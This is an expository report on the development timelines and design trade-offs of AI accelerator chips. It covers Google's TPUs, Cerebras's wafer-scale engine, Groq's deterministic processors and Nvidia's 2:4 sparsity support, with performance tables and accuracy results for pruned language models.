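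The six applications accounted for 95 percent of the TPU's work. Two were fully connected networks, in which every output of one layer feeds every unit of the next. Two were recurrent networks, which process sequences such as sentences step by step, and two were convolutional networks.

| Application | Share of TPU work | Multiply-adds per byte of weights | Share of peak speed reached | Speed relative to the K80 |
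|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected A | 61% (A and B) | 200 | 13% | 16.7 |
| Fully connected B | | 168 | 11% | 60.0 |
| Recurrent A | 29% (A and B) | 64 | 4% | 8.0 |
| Recurrent B | | 96 | 3% | 1.0 |
| Convolutional A | 5% (A and B) | 2,888 | 93% | 25.4 |
| Convolutional B | | 1,750 | 15% | 26.3 |

Memory bandwidth limited the first four networks. To keep the grid busy, a program has to do about 1,350 multiply-adds for every byte of weights it fetches (46 trillion multiply-adds per second divided by 34 billion bytes per second). For a fully connected layer with 8-bit weights, that means a batch of about 1,350 inputs. Fully connected network A ran with a batch of 200, which is 15 percent of 1,350 and close to the 13 percent of peak speed that Google measured. Convolutional networks use each weight at many positions in an image, so they do far more arithmetic per byte. The second convolutional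 network was slow for other reasons, including layers too narrow to fill the grid.

Haste explains only part of this mismatch. In 2014 some people at Google expected batches large enough for the TPU to reach its peak speed. But the developers of fully connected network A required 99 percent of answers within 7 milliseconds, and filling a larger batch would have taken too long. Another application's developers had asked for a 10-millisecond limit in 2014 and shortened it to 7 when they moved to the TPU. A team designing for a new algorithm would have even less experience of how people would use it.

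The TPU was fast because its multipliers took so little chip area and power that it could hold a great many, leave most of them idle and still beat the GPU on five of the six applications. Better memory would have raised its performance per watt from 25–29 times the K80's to 42–68 times, again excluding the server's power. So the hurried chip provided most of the available gain, and waiting for a better one would have added a factor of about two. A hardware penalty may therefore shrink a lot when the first rough chip arrives and less when its successor does.

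### TPUv2, a chip for training

In late 2014, while the factory was making the first TPU, Google's engineers realised that training had become the bottleneck in producing new models. Google began building a training chip, TPUv2, although some people thought it would be too complicated, and deployed it in 2017, between two and three years later. The team was still in a hurry. Norrie, Patil and colleagues list time and staffing as constraints in *Google's Training Chips Revealed*, with the motto "A development day saved is a deployment day earned." Another of the project's rules, according to Jouppi, was "Don't invent anything more than necessary".

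Training required several things that the first TPU lacked, including a number format with a wider range than 8-bit integers, because it makes many tiny corrections to the weights. TPUv2 therefore multiplied numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers the same range as a 32-bit number with fewer significant digits, and added up the products in 32 bits. Google's software already stored numbers in this format, so models could move between CPUs, GPUs and TPUs with little adjustment. The multipliers were also about half the size of those for the standard 16-bit format.

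Training also needs more memory, because the chip must keep each layer's results until it has calculated how to correct the weights. TPUv2 used high-bandwidth memory (HBM), with 20 times the bandwidth of the first TPU's memory. A single chip would still have needed 60 to 400 days to train one of Google's production models, so the designers gave each chip four links to its neighbours, each carrying about 500 billion bits a second, and joined 256 chips into one machine.

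Researchers change training methods often, so the team replaced the first TPU's fixed circuits for activation functions (the simple functions applied after each matrix multiplication) with a general vector unit that programmers could use for many operations. In early 2015, while the team was still designing the chip, other researchers introduced batch normalisation, which rescales the values passing between layers and can make training up to 14 times faster. The chip had to support it, so the team broke it down into additions, multiplications and an inverse square root, then made the vector unit eight times as wide and added a circuit for the inverse square root.

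Transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, appeared in 2017, too late to influence the design of TPUv2. The chip still ran them well because they consist largely of matrix multiplications and dot products. By April 2019 they were as common as recurrent networks in Google's training work. TPUv2 could therefore handle new algorithms made of the same operations as older ones, but it might not run an algorithm that seldom multiplies matrices as well.

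Once a company has a suitable chip, it can improve it considerably without starting again, as Google did when it followed TPUv2 with TPUv3. The designers could make only limited changes to the logic because most of the team was busy with TPUv2's bring-up. They kept the 16-nanometre process, doubled the number of matrix units and raised the clock rate from 700 to 940 megahertz, according to The Next Platform's *What Chip Startups Can Learn from Google's TPU Design Team*. Jouppi (2025) reports in *Architectures for the AI Era* that the full system grew to 1,024 chips and had ten times the performance of its predecessor.

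Later designs also corrected a limitation of the first TPU, which could do only integer arithmetic. *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) concluded that some inference tasks need floating point. Converting a trained network to 8-bit integers can reduce its accuracy in subtle ways, and such problems once delayed the release of a Google model by months.

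### How far the TPU is a precedent

Google finished in 15 months while still hiring the team, first the people who write RTL and then those who verify it. An established team might be faster, but Google's had experience to draw on. Jouppi had been one of the principal architects of the MIPS processor, and Gartenberg mentions a group at Google that had already been exploring chip designs.

The TPU's older manufacturing process is a weaker objection than it seems. It needs fewer mask layers than a leading-edge process, which saved Google perhaps one to three months in the factory. It probably helped more with design and verification, since the TPU was at most half the size of the Haswell chip, had no HBM and needed no links to other TPUs.

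Google was also its own customer. Most TPU applications were written in TensorFlow, Google's own neural network software, and each of the six applications needed only 100 to 1,500 lines of code. The engineers built the TPU's software to accept the same programs as CPUs and GPUs, so teams could move their work over quickly. A company selling chips would have had to support unfamiliar programs before its customers could rely on the chip. Unlike a start-up, OpenAI, Amazon or Meta would share Google's advantage today.

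Google knew what the TPU had to calculate, which is the biggest difference from building a chip for a new algorithm. Engineers had been building special chips for neural networks for at least 25 years, and the main operation was still matrix multiplication. A new learning algorithm would also need a chip for training, so TPUv2's two to three years is a better guide than the first TPU's 15 months. Jouppi's rule of thumb for later TPUs is similar, with more than a year for design and more than a year for deployment. The 15-month figure applies best to a company that has already trained a network by the new method on existing hardware and wants a chip only to run it.

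## New companies with unusual chips: Cerebras and Groq

Unlike Google, which already had work for its first TPU, the American start-ups Cerebras and Groq had to find customers for chip designs that nobody had sold before. Both were founded in 2016 and had a working chip within about four years, but their largest deals came only around the start of 2026. By then most of the demand was for large language models, which hardly existed when they chose their designs.

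### One processor on a whole wafer

Most companies have their wafers cut into separate chips, but Cerebras keeps nearly the whole wafer as one processor. Its third-generation Wafer-Scale Engine, the WSE-3, is a 21.5-centimetre square of silicon with a grid of about 900,000 small processors, or cores. Each core has 48 kilobytes of memory and a router that can pass a number to a neighbouring core in one clock cycle, according to *Exploring Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels on the Cerebras CS-3* (Shah, Di and Becchi, 2026). The memory is SRAM, a fast but bulky type that designers can place beside the arithmetic circuits. Together, the cores have 44 gigabytes of it, with a bandwidth of 21,000 trillion bytes a second, over 6,000 times that of an H100.

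Cerebras (2026) explains in its share prospectus that its founders expected communication to limit AI, and that data move much faster within a chip than between chips. Other companies had tried to sell wafer-sized processors and failed.

One reason was defects. Suppose a factory leaves one defect in every ten square centimetres of silicon. A chip of 840 square millimetres, about the largest before Cerebras, has 0.84 defects on average and a 43 percent chance of having none (e^−0.84). The whole wafer has about 46 defects and almost no chance of being perfect. Cerebras made each core about a twentieth of a square millimetre and added spares, so it can switch off a faulty core and route data around it. Memory manufacturers already used spare circuits this way.

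The cores also need connections across the whole wafer. A factory prints a wafer one rectangle, or die, at a time and leaves gaps between the dies for the saw. The first Cerebras wafer had 84 dies, and the company extended the wiring across the gaps, as *Fast Stencil-Code Computation on a Wafer-Scale Processor* (2020) describes. Cerebras did this within an existing manufacturing process.

Power and heat caused further trouble. Silicon and circuit boards expand by different amounts as they warm up, and across 21.5 centimetres the difference can crack the wafer. Cooling water that flows across the wafer warms up before it reaches the far side. The founders write that they "failed for a long time" before Cerebras developed packaging materials that tolerate the expansion and a system that supplies power and cooling evenly over the surface.

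Outside researchers have used Cerebras's machines, so the evidence isn't limited to the prospectus, which is a sales document. EPCC, the supercomputing centre at the University of Edinburgh, hosts a first-generation system with about 350,000 cores. *TensorFlow as a DSL for stencil-based computation* (2022) used it to run stencil codes, which repeatedly update each point of a grid from its neighbours, as many physics simulations do. The wafer can therefore run programs quite unlike the neural networks that Cerebras built it for.

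### Skipping zeros one at a time

Many of the numbers in a neural network can be zero, and multiplying by zero is wasted work. Cores on the wafer can start a calculation when a number arrives from a neighbour, so if the sender leaves out the zeros, the receiver does no work for them. *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that this works wherever the zeros fall in the data.

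Shah and colleagues tested the idea on matrices too large to fit on the wafer in full. Their program sends each non-zero value paired with its column number. When a pair arrives, a core multiplies the value by the matching number in its memory and adds the product to a running total. Each pair takes two 32-bit words, while sending the full matrix takes one word per entry, so the method reduces traffic only when more than half of the entries are zero.

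When 90 percent of the matrix entries were zero, the wafer was up to 100 times as fast as a CPU, and its lead grew with the size of the matrix. It was up to 20 times as fast in a related operation that calculates only selected entries of a product. When more than 99 percent of the entries were zero, the lead shrank and sometimes disappeared, because sending data between the host computer and the wafer took longer than the arithmetic. The test did not include a GPU, so it doesn't show whether the wafer is the best machine for this work.

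Shah and colleagues had to write these programs in Cerebras's low-level language. The company's interface for PyTorch, the software in which most researchers write neural networks, still stores every zero and marks its position with a mask, so researchers who use it may save arithmetic but not memory.

The ability to skip zeros also inflates the advertised speed. The wafer in the CS-4, a system Cerebras launched in August 2026, has a peak of 250 petaflops (quadrillions of operations a second) if it can skip zeros and 25 if it can't, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*. A chip would gain this tenfold speedup if nine numbers in ten were zero and skipping them took no time.

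### Cerebras from founding to a large order

Cerebras delivered its first systems in 2020 and its second generation in 2022. Its revenue in 2022 was $24.6 million, less than Hooker's lowest estimate for the cost of developing a single chip. Revenue rose to $78.7 million in 2023, $290.3 million in 2024 and $510 million in 2025. *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* (Burke, 2026) reports that two organisations in the United Arab Emirates provided 86 percent of the 2025 revenue. The company filed to sell shares in September 2024 and withdrew the filing in October 2025, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026). It eventually raised $5.55 billion in May 2026.

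The largest order came in January 2026, when OpenAI agreed to deploy 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems. Cerebras values the agreement at more than $20 billion, while *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts it at over $10 billion. The two companies also agreed to design future models and Cerebras hardware together, so they will match algorithm and chip partly by changing the algorithm.

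By November 2026 Cerebras expected adjusted revenue of $940–960 million for the year and had $26.1 billion of contracted work still to deliver, according to CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* (2026). Its next wafer was in system testing and due for release in summer 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Rallies 13% After-Hours* (2026).

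### Groq's fixed timetable

Jonathan Ross, who had worked on Google's TPU, founded Groq in 2016. Groq kept the chip at an ordinary size but changed how it is controlled. The company developed the compiler before the hardware, according to WikiChip Fuse's *Groq Tensor Streaming Processor Delivers 1 PetaOPS of Compute*.

In most processors, the time an instruction takes depends on conditions such as whether its data is already in the cache. Groq, like Google with the first TPU, left out caches and the circuits that reorder instructions. This makes the processor deterministic, meaning that every operation takes a known number of clock cycles, so the compiler can set the exact cycle for each instruction before the program starts.

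*Think Fast* (Abts, Ross and colleagues, 2020) describes a chip divided into strips, each with a single job. Some strips multiply matrices, some do other arithmetic on lists of numbers, some rearrange data and some store it. Numbers move horizontally from strip to strip, and instructions move vertically within each strip. *Nvidia* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026) compares the arrangement to a systolic array, the type of grid in Google's TPU.

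Groq's chips keep a model's weights in SRAM and have no HBM. The first chip had 230 megabytes of SRAM and could do 750 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Patel and colleagues. WikiChip Fuse gives a figure a third higher, perhaps because it assumes a faster clock. Most models need many such chips, so Groq extended the compiler's schedule to groups of chips in a 2022 paper. Since the compiler sets when each number leaves one chip and reaches the next, the chips don't have to exchange requests and replies. The compiler can also send data by two routes at once without causing congestion, as Zellic, a security firm, explains in its account of the two papers.

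A fixed timetable also helps manage power and heat. The compiler can predict the chip's power draw at each tick, so the power supply can prepare for surges. This reduces voltage drops by more than 60 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), and spreading the heat more evenly raises performance by 10 to 11 percent.

The drawback is that the steps of the calculation have to be predictable. Nvidia's plan for language models therefore splits each layer between two kinds of chip. GPUs run attention, which compares the current word with stored results for all the earlier ones and so needs more memory as the conversation grows. Groq's chips run the feed-forward network, which suits them because its weights are fixed. A learning algorithm would probably be hard to schedule in advance if the connections it changes are determined only while it runs.

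### A failed second chip and the deal with Nvidia

Groq made its first chip on a 14-nanometre process when most rivals were using 7 nanometres. The older process was mature, which suited a company with an untested design. Patel and colleagues date the tape-out to 2020, but WikiChip Fuse had already described the chip in November 2019, so the first tape-out was probably earlier.

Groq's second chip never went on sale. The company designed it for a 4-nanometre process at Samsung, but its links to other chips couldn't reach their planned speed of 112 billion bits a second, and the design malfunctioned. Every large accelerator needs such links, so the failure was in an ordinary part of the chip rather than the part that made it unusual. Groq lost a generation of chips as a result, and in late 2025 it was selling a 14-nanometre design while its competitors were preparing to move to 3 nanometres.

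On 24 December 2025, Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology and hired Ross and several colleagues. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025) reported that Groq would continue as an independent company. Alex Davis, whose firm had invested in Groq, gave the price as $20 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025). Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025) puts Groq's valuation before the deal at close to $7 billion.

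Nvidia presented a Groq chip less than three months later, in March 2026. On 24 August, it announced that racks of 256 chips were in full production and that Nebius, a cloud company, would have them running later that year (Avcıoğlu, 2026, *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase*).

The chip that went into production eight months after the licence was Groq's third design. Nvidia had no part in designing it, so the eight months don't show how quickly Nvidia could develop a new chip. Nvidia contributed to the rack and connected it to its GPUs. The deal shows that a large company can get a chip sooner if someone else has already done the design work. The price was about 40 times the half a billion dollars that a leading-edge chip can cost to design, although it also covered experienced staff and rights to future products.

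### Why wide use took so much longer than the chips

| Milestone | Cerebras | Groq |
|---|---|---|
| Founding | 2016 | 2016 |
| First chip | By 2020 | 2019 or 2020 |
| First systems for customers | 2020 | Unclear |
| Second generation | 2022 | Never sold |
| Third generation | Announced in March 2024 | In production under Nvidia in August 2026 |
| Largest deal | OpenAI, January 2026, over $20 billion | Nvidia, December 2025, about $20 billion |

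Groq took three to four years to produce its first chip. That is close to the typical 35 months for a leading-edge chip, especially since it includes raising money, hiring and writing the compiler. Cerebras took about four years, even though it had to invent ways to connect, power and cool a wafer. The unusual designs therefore don't seem to have delayed the first silicon by more than about a year.

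Cerebras says weak demand held it back in the following years because "the market wasn't ready." The company has an interest in this explanation, but the dates partly support it. OpenAI placed its order almost two years after the WSE-3 became available, so a new generation of silicon did not prompt it.

Some of the delay was also the company's choice. In March 2024 Cerebras was still announcing the WSE-3 as a chip for training large models. By August it had an inference service, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis called the fastest it had measured. For its first four years on the market, Cerebras had sold the wafer mainly for training, which GPUs did well enough. The early wafers would also have been less convenient for inference. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights needs 140 gigabytes of memory, or eight first-generation wafers but only four WSE-3s.

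Technical trouble explains more of Groq's delay, because the failure of its second chip left it with an ageing product. The market also mattered. *Software-defined Hardware with Groq's Tensor Streaming Processor* (Ling, 2022) lists the company's target markets as large cloud companies, government, scientific computing, self-driving cars and high-performance devices outside data centres, but doesn't include chatbots. Cost was another obstacle. Patel and colleagues argue that Groq's chips on their own are too expensive for serving large numbers of users, although some customers will pay extra for speed.

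A large AI company with a proven new algorithm could avoid most of the market delay because, like Google in 2013, it would be its own customer. It would still need the three or four years that the first chips took, or somewhat less if it already had a design team. A start-up that builds a chip for an algorithm nobody uses yet would face both delays, one after the other.

Cerebras and Groq are also survivors. Graphcore, a British company of the same generation, built a chip with 1,472 independent cores and a large on-chip memory. Its products worked, and *DABench-LLM* (2026) still benchmarks them alongside those of Cerebras and SambaNova, another start-up. But Graphcore didn't become a lasting independent rival to Nvidia, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank bought it in 2024. Cerebras and Groq may therefore give too favourable a picture of a new chip's chances, even if they are a fair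 guide to how long the engineering takes.

### How designs from 2016 came to suit language models

Groq originally designed its chip for convolutional networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera* (2026). In the slides *Groq's Tensor Streaming Processor (TSP)* (2020), Abts, Groq's chief architect, emphasises speed at a batch size of one, which requires very fast memory. Language models also need very fast memory when they generate text.

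The table shows how many operations per byte a program must do to keep each chip busy. Cerebras hasn't published a peak speed for the WSE-3 without zero-skipping, so the figure here is half that of the CS-4's wafer, which The Next Web describes as a version of the same chip with exactly double the speed.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Trillion bytes per second | Operations per byte needed |
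|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v7 (8-bit) | 4,614 | 7.37 | 626 |
| Nvidia H100 (16-bit) | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
| Groq 3 (8-bit) | 1,230 | 150 | 8 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 (16-bit) | 12,500 | 21,000 | 0.6 |

A language model serving one user does one or two operations per byte read from memory. By this measure, it can use less than 1 percent of an H100's peak speed and up to a quarter of a Groq 3's. The WSE-3 has more memory bandwidth than the model needs to run at the chip's peak speed.

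Cerebras's measured speed advantage is smaller but still large. On Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, Cerebras produced 2,457 tokens a second in April 2026, against 164 for the fastest of four large cloud services. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it produced 1,735 against 458, making it less than four times as fast. That model uses only a small part of its weights for each token, so other chips have less to fetch. Cerebras published both comparisons, using its own measurements and those of Artificial Analysis.

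The wafer has 2,625 times the bandwidth of Nvidia's B200, a recent GPU, but the largest of these leads is only 15 times. Cloud services can combine the bandwidth of several GPUs by spreading a model over them. The wafer also has delays besides reading weights. Reading 140 gigabytes of weights at 21,000 trillion bytes a second takes about 7 microseconds, which would allow 150,000 tokens a second if nothing else took time. Cerebras reached less than 2 percent of that on Llama, so most of the time per token must be spent on other work, such as moving results between cores and between wafers.

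Artificial Analysis also tested Nvidia's Groq rack on Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion weights. The rack produced 3,431 tokens a second, about four times as many as the next-fastest public service. But it handled one request at a time on a private connection, while the other services shared their machines among many customers. Tom's Hardware adds that Nvidia gave no results for models with a trillion weights, for which memory capacity is the main difficulty. A Groq 3 chip holds only 500 megabytes, so even Gemma 4's 31 billion weights, at 8 bits each, fill 62 chips.

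Both designs suit only part of the work of running a model. When a model reads a prompt, it can process many tokens together and use each weight many times. GPUs do this well, and more cheaply. AMD (2026) announced in July that Cerebras would use AMD's GPUs alongside its own wafers, and Cerebras now processes prompts on those GPUs. Nvidia likewise sells its Groq racks to complement GPUs.

The chips have also changed since 2016. The Groq 3 has more than twice the memory of the first Groq chip but only about 1.6 times its peak speed, so the design now favours memory even more. But the layout is very similar, and the decision to rely on SRAM dates from before the boom. That decision also suited language models because slow memory limits many kinds of program, not just the ones the designers had in mind. The ability of Cerebras's wafer to skip zeros has mattered less, and the company attributes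 its speed on language models to memory bandwidth. A design that suits the next algorithm may still not save the company that made it, as happened with Graphcore, which also relied on a large on-chip memory.

Anyone estimating the hardware penalty of a new algorithm should therefore test it on these chips as well as GPUs. A method in which every copy of a network keeps changing its own weights would leave an H100's arithmetic circuits almost idle, but the WSE-3 has enough bandwidth to keep its circuits busy, provided that all the copies fit in its 44 gigabytes of memory. Getting enough wafers might be harder. CNA reported that in November 2026 Cerebras didn't have the capacity for a broad rollout of OpenAI's faster service for a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

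## A feature added to an existing chip line: sparsity in Nvidia's GPUs

Cerebras and Groq each had to design a whole chip and then find buyers for it. Nvidia already had a chip and buyers, so it only had to add a feature to its next GPU to support sparsity, which saves work by setting many of a network's weights to zero. Even so, the first GPU to support sparsity, the A100, came out in 2020, about five years after research drew attention to the idea in 2015. The A100 could skip zeros in only one fixed pattern, and few people have used the feature since.

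### Why scattered zeros don't speed up a GPU

A trained network usually has far more weights than it needs. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Pool, Tran and colleagues (2015) removed the extra weights through a procedure known as pruning. They trained a network in the ordinary way to find out which connections mattered, deleted every connection whose weight was below a threshold, and then retrained the rest. Accuracy fell significantly without the retraining, but with it they could reduce the number of weights nearly thirteenfold without losing accuracy, according to Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues (2021) in *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks*, Nvidia's main paper on the subject. Pruning dates back to at least 1997, the year of some earlier work that Mishra and colleagues also cite.

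Cutting the number of weights by a factor of thirteen cuts the multiplications by roughly the same factor, but GPUs ran the pruned networks hardly any faster. The networks sometimes ran more slowly, even with 95 percent of their weights removed. Nvidia gave three reasons in a 2020 talk, which concern arithmetic, memory access and storage.

A GPU's matrix unit performs a fixed block of multiplications at each step, and a zero occupies a multiplier just as any other number does. To skip the zeros, the unit would have to find each non-zero weight and its matching input. Rows also differ in how many non-zero weights they have, so some multipliers would finish early and sit idle.

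GPUs read memory in wide blocks, so if the useful numbers are scattered, most of each block is wasted. The chip also has to read a weight's position before it knows which input to fetch, so the second read can't start until the first finishes.

Storing the positions of the non-zero weights also takes memory. In a common format for sparse matrices, each non-zero weight is stored with its column number, which takes at least 16 bits even in a modest matrix. With a 16-bit column number, an 8-bit weight occupies 24 bits, so the compressed matrix is smaller than the full one only if fewer than a third of the weights are non-zero. If 90 percent of the weights are zero, compression saves 70 percent of the memory.

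Some researchers designed new chips for scattered zeros. *Enabling Unstructured Sparse Acceleration on Structured Sparse Accelerators* (2024) cites several, including SCNN, which is built for convolutional networks, and SIGMA, whose flexible internal wiring handles irregular matrices during training. Google left circuits for sparsity out of its first TPU to save time. Other researchers kept the GPU and restricted where the zeros could go. A matrix unit can easily skip whole blocks of zero weights, but Mishra and colleagues report that networks pruned this way need larger layers to stay accurate, which reduces the saving.

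### Two weights in four

Nvidia chose a pattern between scattered zeros and whole blocks of zeros. In 2:4 sparsity, a form of structured sparsity, each group of four consecutive weights in a row must contain at least two zeros. The table shows a row of eight made-up weights. Pruning keeps the two largest weights in each group, ignoring their signs, and sets the other two to zero.

| Position in the group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
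|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weight | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Weight after pruning | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Input | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

The GPU stores only the four remaining weights, each with a 2-bit index for its position. The indices are 00 and 11 in the first group and 01 and 11 in the second. To multiply the row by the inputs, a selector circuit uses the indices to pick out the matching inputs, which are 2, 3, 1 and 2. Four multiplications then give 1.6 − 1.8 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.5. The original row needs eight multiplications and gives 2.7, so pruning has changed the result considerably, and retraining has to compensate.

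Four 16-bit weights normally take 64 bits. Compressed, they are stored as two 16-bit weights and two 2-bit indices, which take 36 bits, a saving of 44 percent. The saving shrinks as the weights get shorter, because the indices stay the same size. It is 38 percent for 8-bit weights (20 bits instead of 32) and 25 percent for 4-bit weights (12 instead of 16).

The fixed number of weights per group solves the problems that scattered zeros cause, because every multiplier finishes at the same time and the GPU can calculate each group's memory location instead of looking it up. According to *Learning N:M Fine-grained Structured Sparse Neural Networks From Scratch* (Zhou, Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), the sparse unit completes a block of work in one clock cycle, while the ordinary unit takes two.

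But the hardware can't use any other pattern. A group with three or four zeros still takes up two places, so even the thirteenfold reduction of 2015 would give at most a twofold speedup. If only one weight in four can be removed from a network, there is no speedup, because the GPU has to treat the network as dense. Only one of the two matrices in a multiplication can be sparse. Programmers also have to compress the weights first and call a special instruction, as *Dissecting Tensor Cores via Microbenchmarks* (2022) explains. The same paper describes the A100's matrix units as the first general-purpose hardware to support this kind of sparsity.

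### What Nvidia tested in 2021

Mishra and colleagues wanted a method that would work for any network without special tuning. They trained each network normally, set the two smallest weights in every group of four to zero, and repeated the training run with the same settings, starting from the surviving weights and keeping the zeros in place. The second run doubles the cost of training, and a company can recover the extra cost only if it uses the network heavily. Zhou and colleagues proposed avoiding the extra run by training the sparse network from the start.

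Most networks stayed about as accurate after pruning. Of 20 image recognition networks, none lost more than 0.2 percentage points, and ResNet-50 went from 76.1 to 76.2 percent. Object detection networks, translation networks and the language model BERT-Large also matched their dense versions. Seven small networks did worse, and one of them, SqueezeNet, lost four points. Nvidia recovered the loss by reordering the columns of the weight matrices before pruning, which spread large weights across groups so that fewer were removed. A few image generators got somewhat worse, despite the paper's general claim that accuracy was maintained.

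For BERT-Large, the researchers had to repeat the long first phase of training on general text, because the later phase, on a specific task, used too little data to recover the accuracy lost to pruning. The recipe therefore requires the most extra training for the largest networks.

Speed was harder to demonstrate. The A100's peak doubles with sparsity, from 312 to 624 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and large multiplications came close to this doubling in Nvidia's tests, while smaller ones gained less. But the paper timed only single multiplications, and a network also does work that sparsity doesn't affect. If multiplications with pruned weights take up a share f of the running time and become twice as fast, then

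speedup of the whole network = 1 ÷ (1 − f/2).

With f at two thirds, the network runs 1.5 times as fast. BERT-Large shows the same speedup in A100 slides hosted by ALCF (2021), a supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, but the two runs compared there used different batch sizes, so the comparison isn't exact.

### Language models lose more and gain less

BERT-Large is small by current standards, and later language models have tolerated the pattern less well. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) tested the pattern on two models with 8 billion weights each. The table gives the results for one of them, Llama 3.1, running in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

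| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 6.36 | 55% |
| 2:4, no retraining | 17.82 | 3% |
| 2:4, retrained on 1 billion tokens | 8.25 | 31% |
| 2:4, retrained on 13 billion tokens | 8.19 | 63% |

Qin used 250 problems, so the margin of error is about six points and the last model isn't clearly better than the dense one. That model, Sparse-Llama, came from Red Hat, a software company. Qin retrained the other pruned model on different data, so the amount of retraining may not explain the whole difference. But one solves twice as many problems as the other, even though their perplexity is nearly the same. Researchers who judge a pruned model by perplexity alone can easily think it has recovered when it hasn't.

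With both models using FP8 on an H100, Sparse-Llama read prompts 27 percent faster than the dense model and generated text 16 to 18 percent faster. With 16-bit weights, the sparse model was no faster at reading prompts and was slower at generating text for a single user. *SpenseGPT* (2026) found that sparse multiplications on Nvidia's newer B200 were up to twice as fast as dense ones for large batches but sometimes slower for small ones.

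Larger advertised speedups probably come partly from the number format. Neural Magic, which wrote software for sparse FP8 models, advertised 1.7 times lower latency and 1.5 times as many queries per second. Qin's measurements give almost the same ratios, 1.7 and 1.5, for sparse FP8 against dense 16-bit. Most of that gain comes from switching to FP8, which alone improved latency by a factor of 1.5 and queries per second by a factor of 1.3.

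This is the main difficulty for sparsity. A company that wants a faster model can either prune it or use shorter numbers. Qin found that shorter numbers were both faster and more accurate, as long as the GPU offered a shorter format. Rounding a number to fewer bits changes it slightly, and each extra bit halves the error. Pruning removes half of the numbers, and using more bits for the rest doesn't recover them.

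Qin illustrates this with random numbers from a bell curve. The two smallest in magnitude in each group of four account for 13.2 percent of the sum of squares on average, so deleting them causes a relative error of √0.132, or about 36 percent. Rounding all the numbers causes a smaller error: 0.6 percent at 8 bits, 11.7 percent at 4 bits and 27.4 percent at 3 bits. Retraining can adapt the network to its missing weights, but a network rounded to 8 bits hardly needs retraining.

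The organisation behind the PyTorch software published a comparison in which a Llama model with 4-bit weights and 2:4 sparsity scored 66.8 on average, against 66.4 for 2-bit weights without sparsity and 70.7 for the original model. The comparison treats the two compressed versions as equally compressed. According to Qin, however, a format like the sparse one takes about 3.1 bits per weight once the indices and other overheads are included, so the sparse version scored 0.4 points higher but used about 50% more memory.

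### Few users, and another attempt in Rubin

Nvidia kept sparse matrix units in every generation after the A100 and used them in its advertising. The H100's headline figure of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second is its speed with 2:4 sparsity, which is twice its dense speed. SemiAnalysis says "no one uses" 2:4 sparsity.

Software support came late and didn't last. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, but Red Hat (2024) still had to write its own kernels to combine FP8 with 2:4 sparsity in vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models. In March 2026, about fifteen months after Red Hat's work, vLLM's maintainers removed 2:4 support, and LLM Compressor, a companion program that prepares models for vLLM, dropped it too. Qin reports that both did so because few people used it. Retraining Sparse-Llama took less than a thousandth of the roughly 15 trillion tokens that Meta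 used for the original model, so the computing needed for retraining can't be the only obstacle. Someone also has to repeat the work and check the accuracy for every new model, and in Qin's tests the gain was 27 percent at best.

Chip designers reacted to the low demand. SemiAnalysis reports that when Nvidia upgraded its Blackwell generation, it raised the dense speed for 4-bit numbers by half but did not change the sparse speed. AMD removed sparsity for several short number formats from its MI355X to save chip area.

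Blackwell had also changed the pattern for 4-bit numbers, so anyone who had adapted a network to the A100's pattern had to adapt it again. The new pattern divides eight weights into four neighbouring pairs and keeps two pairs. This allows only 6 ways to choose four weights out of eight, compared with 36 under the old pattern, so pruning more often has to delete a large weight because its neighbour is small. Qin measured multiplications 1.4 times as fast as dense ones, but a Llama model retrained for the new pattern on a billion tokens solved 13 percent of the mathematics problems, compared with 46 percent for the dense 4-bit model. Sparse-Llama did not help, because converting it to pairs deletes a third of its remaining weights.

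Rubin, the generation that followed in 2026, has what Nvidia calls adaptive sparsity. Nvidia's specifications list a single Rubin GPU at 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second for inference and 35 quadrillion for training. According to a footnote, only the inference figure assumes sparsity. For 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, Nvidia lists only dense speeds.

The new feature can create zeros while the model is running. In attention, a language model calculates a score for each earlier token and uses it to weight that token. According to Nvidia, Rubin calculates all the scores, compresses them to the 2:4 pattern in hardware, and does the remaining steps only for the scores it has kept. No one has to retrain the model. Qin tried the same kind of pruning in software, and the perplexity of a Llama model rose only from 7.23 to 7.29. On older GPUs, however, selecting and compressing the scores took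 so long that the next multiplication ran at about half its dense speed, a delay that dedicated circuits could remove.

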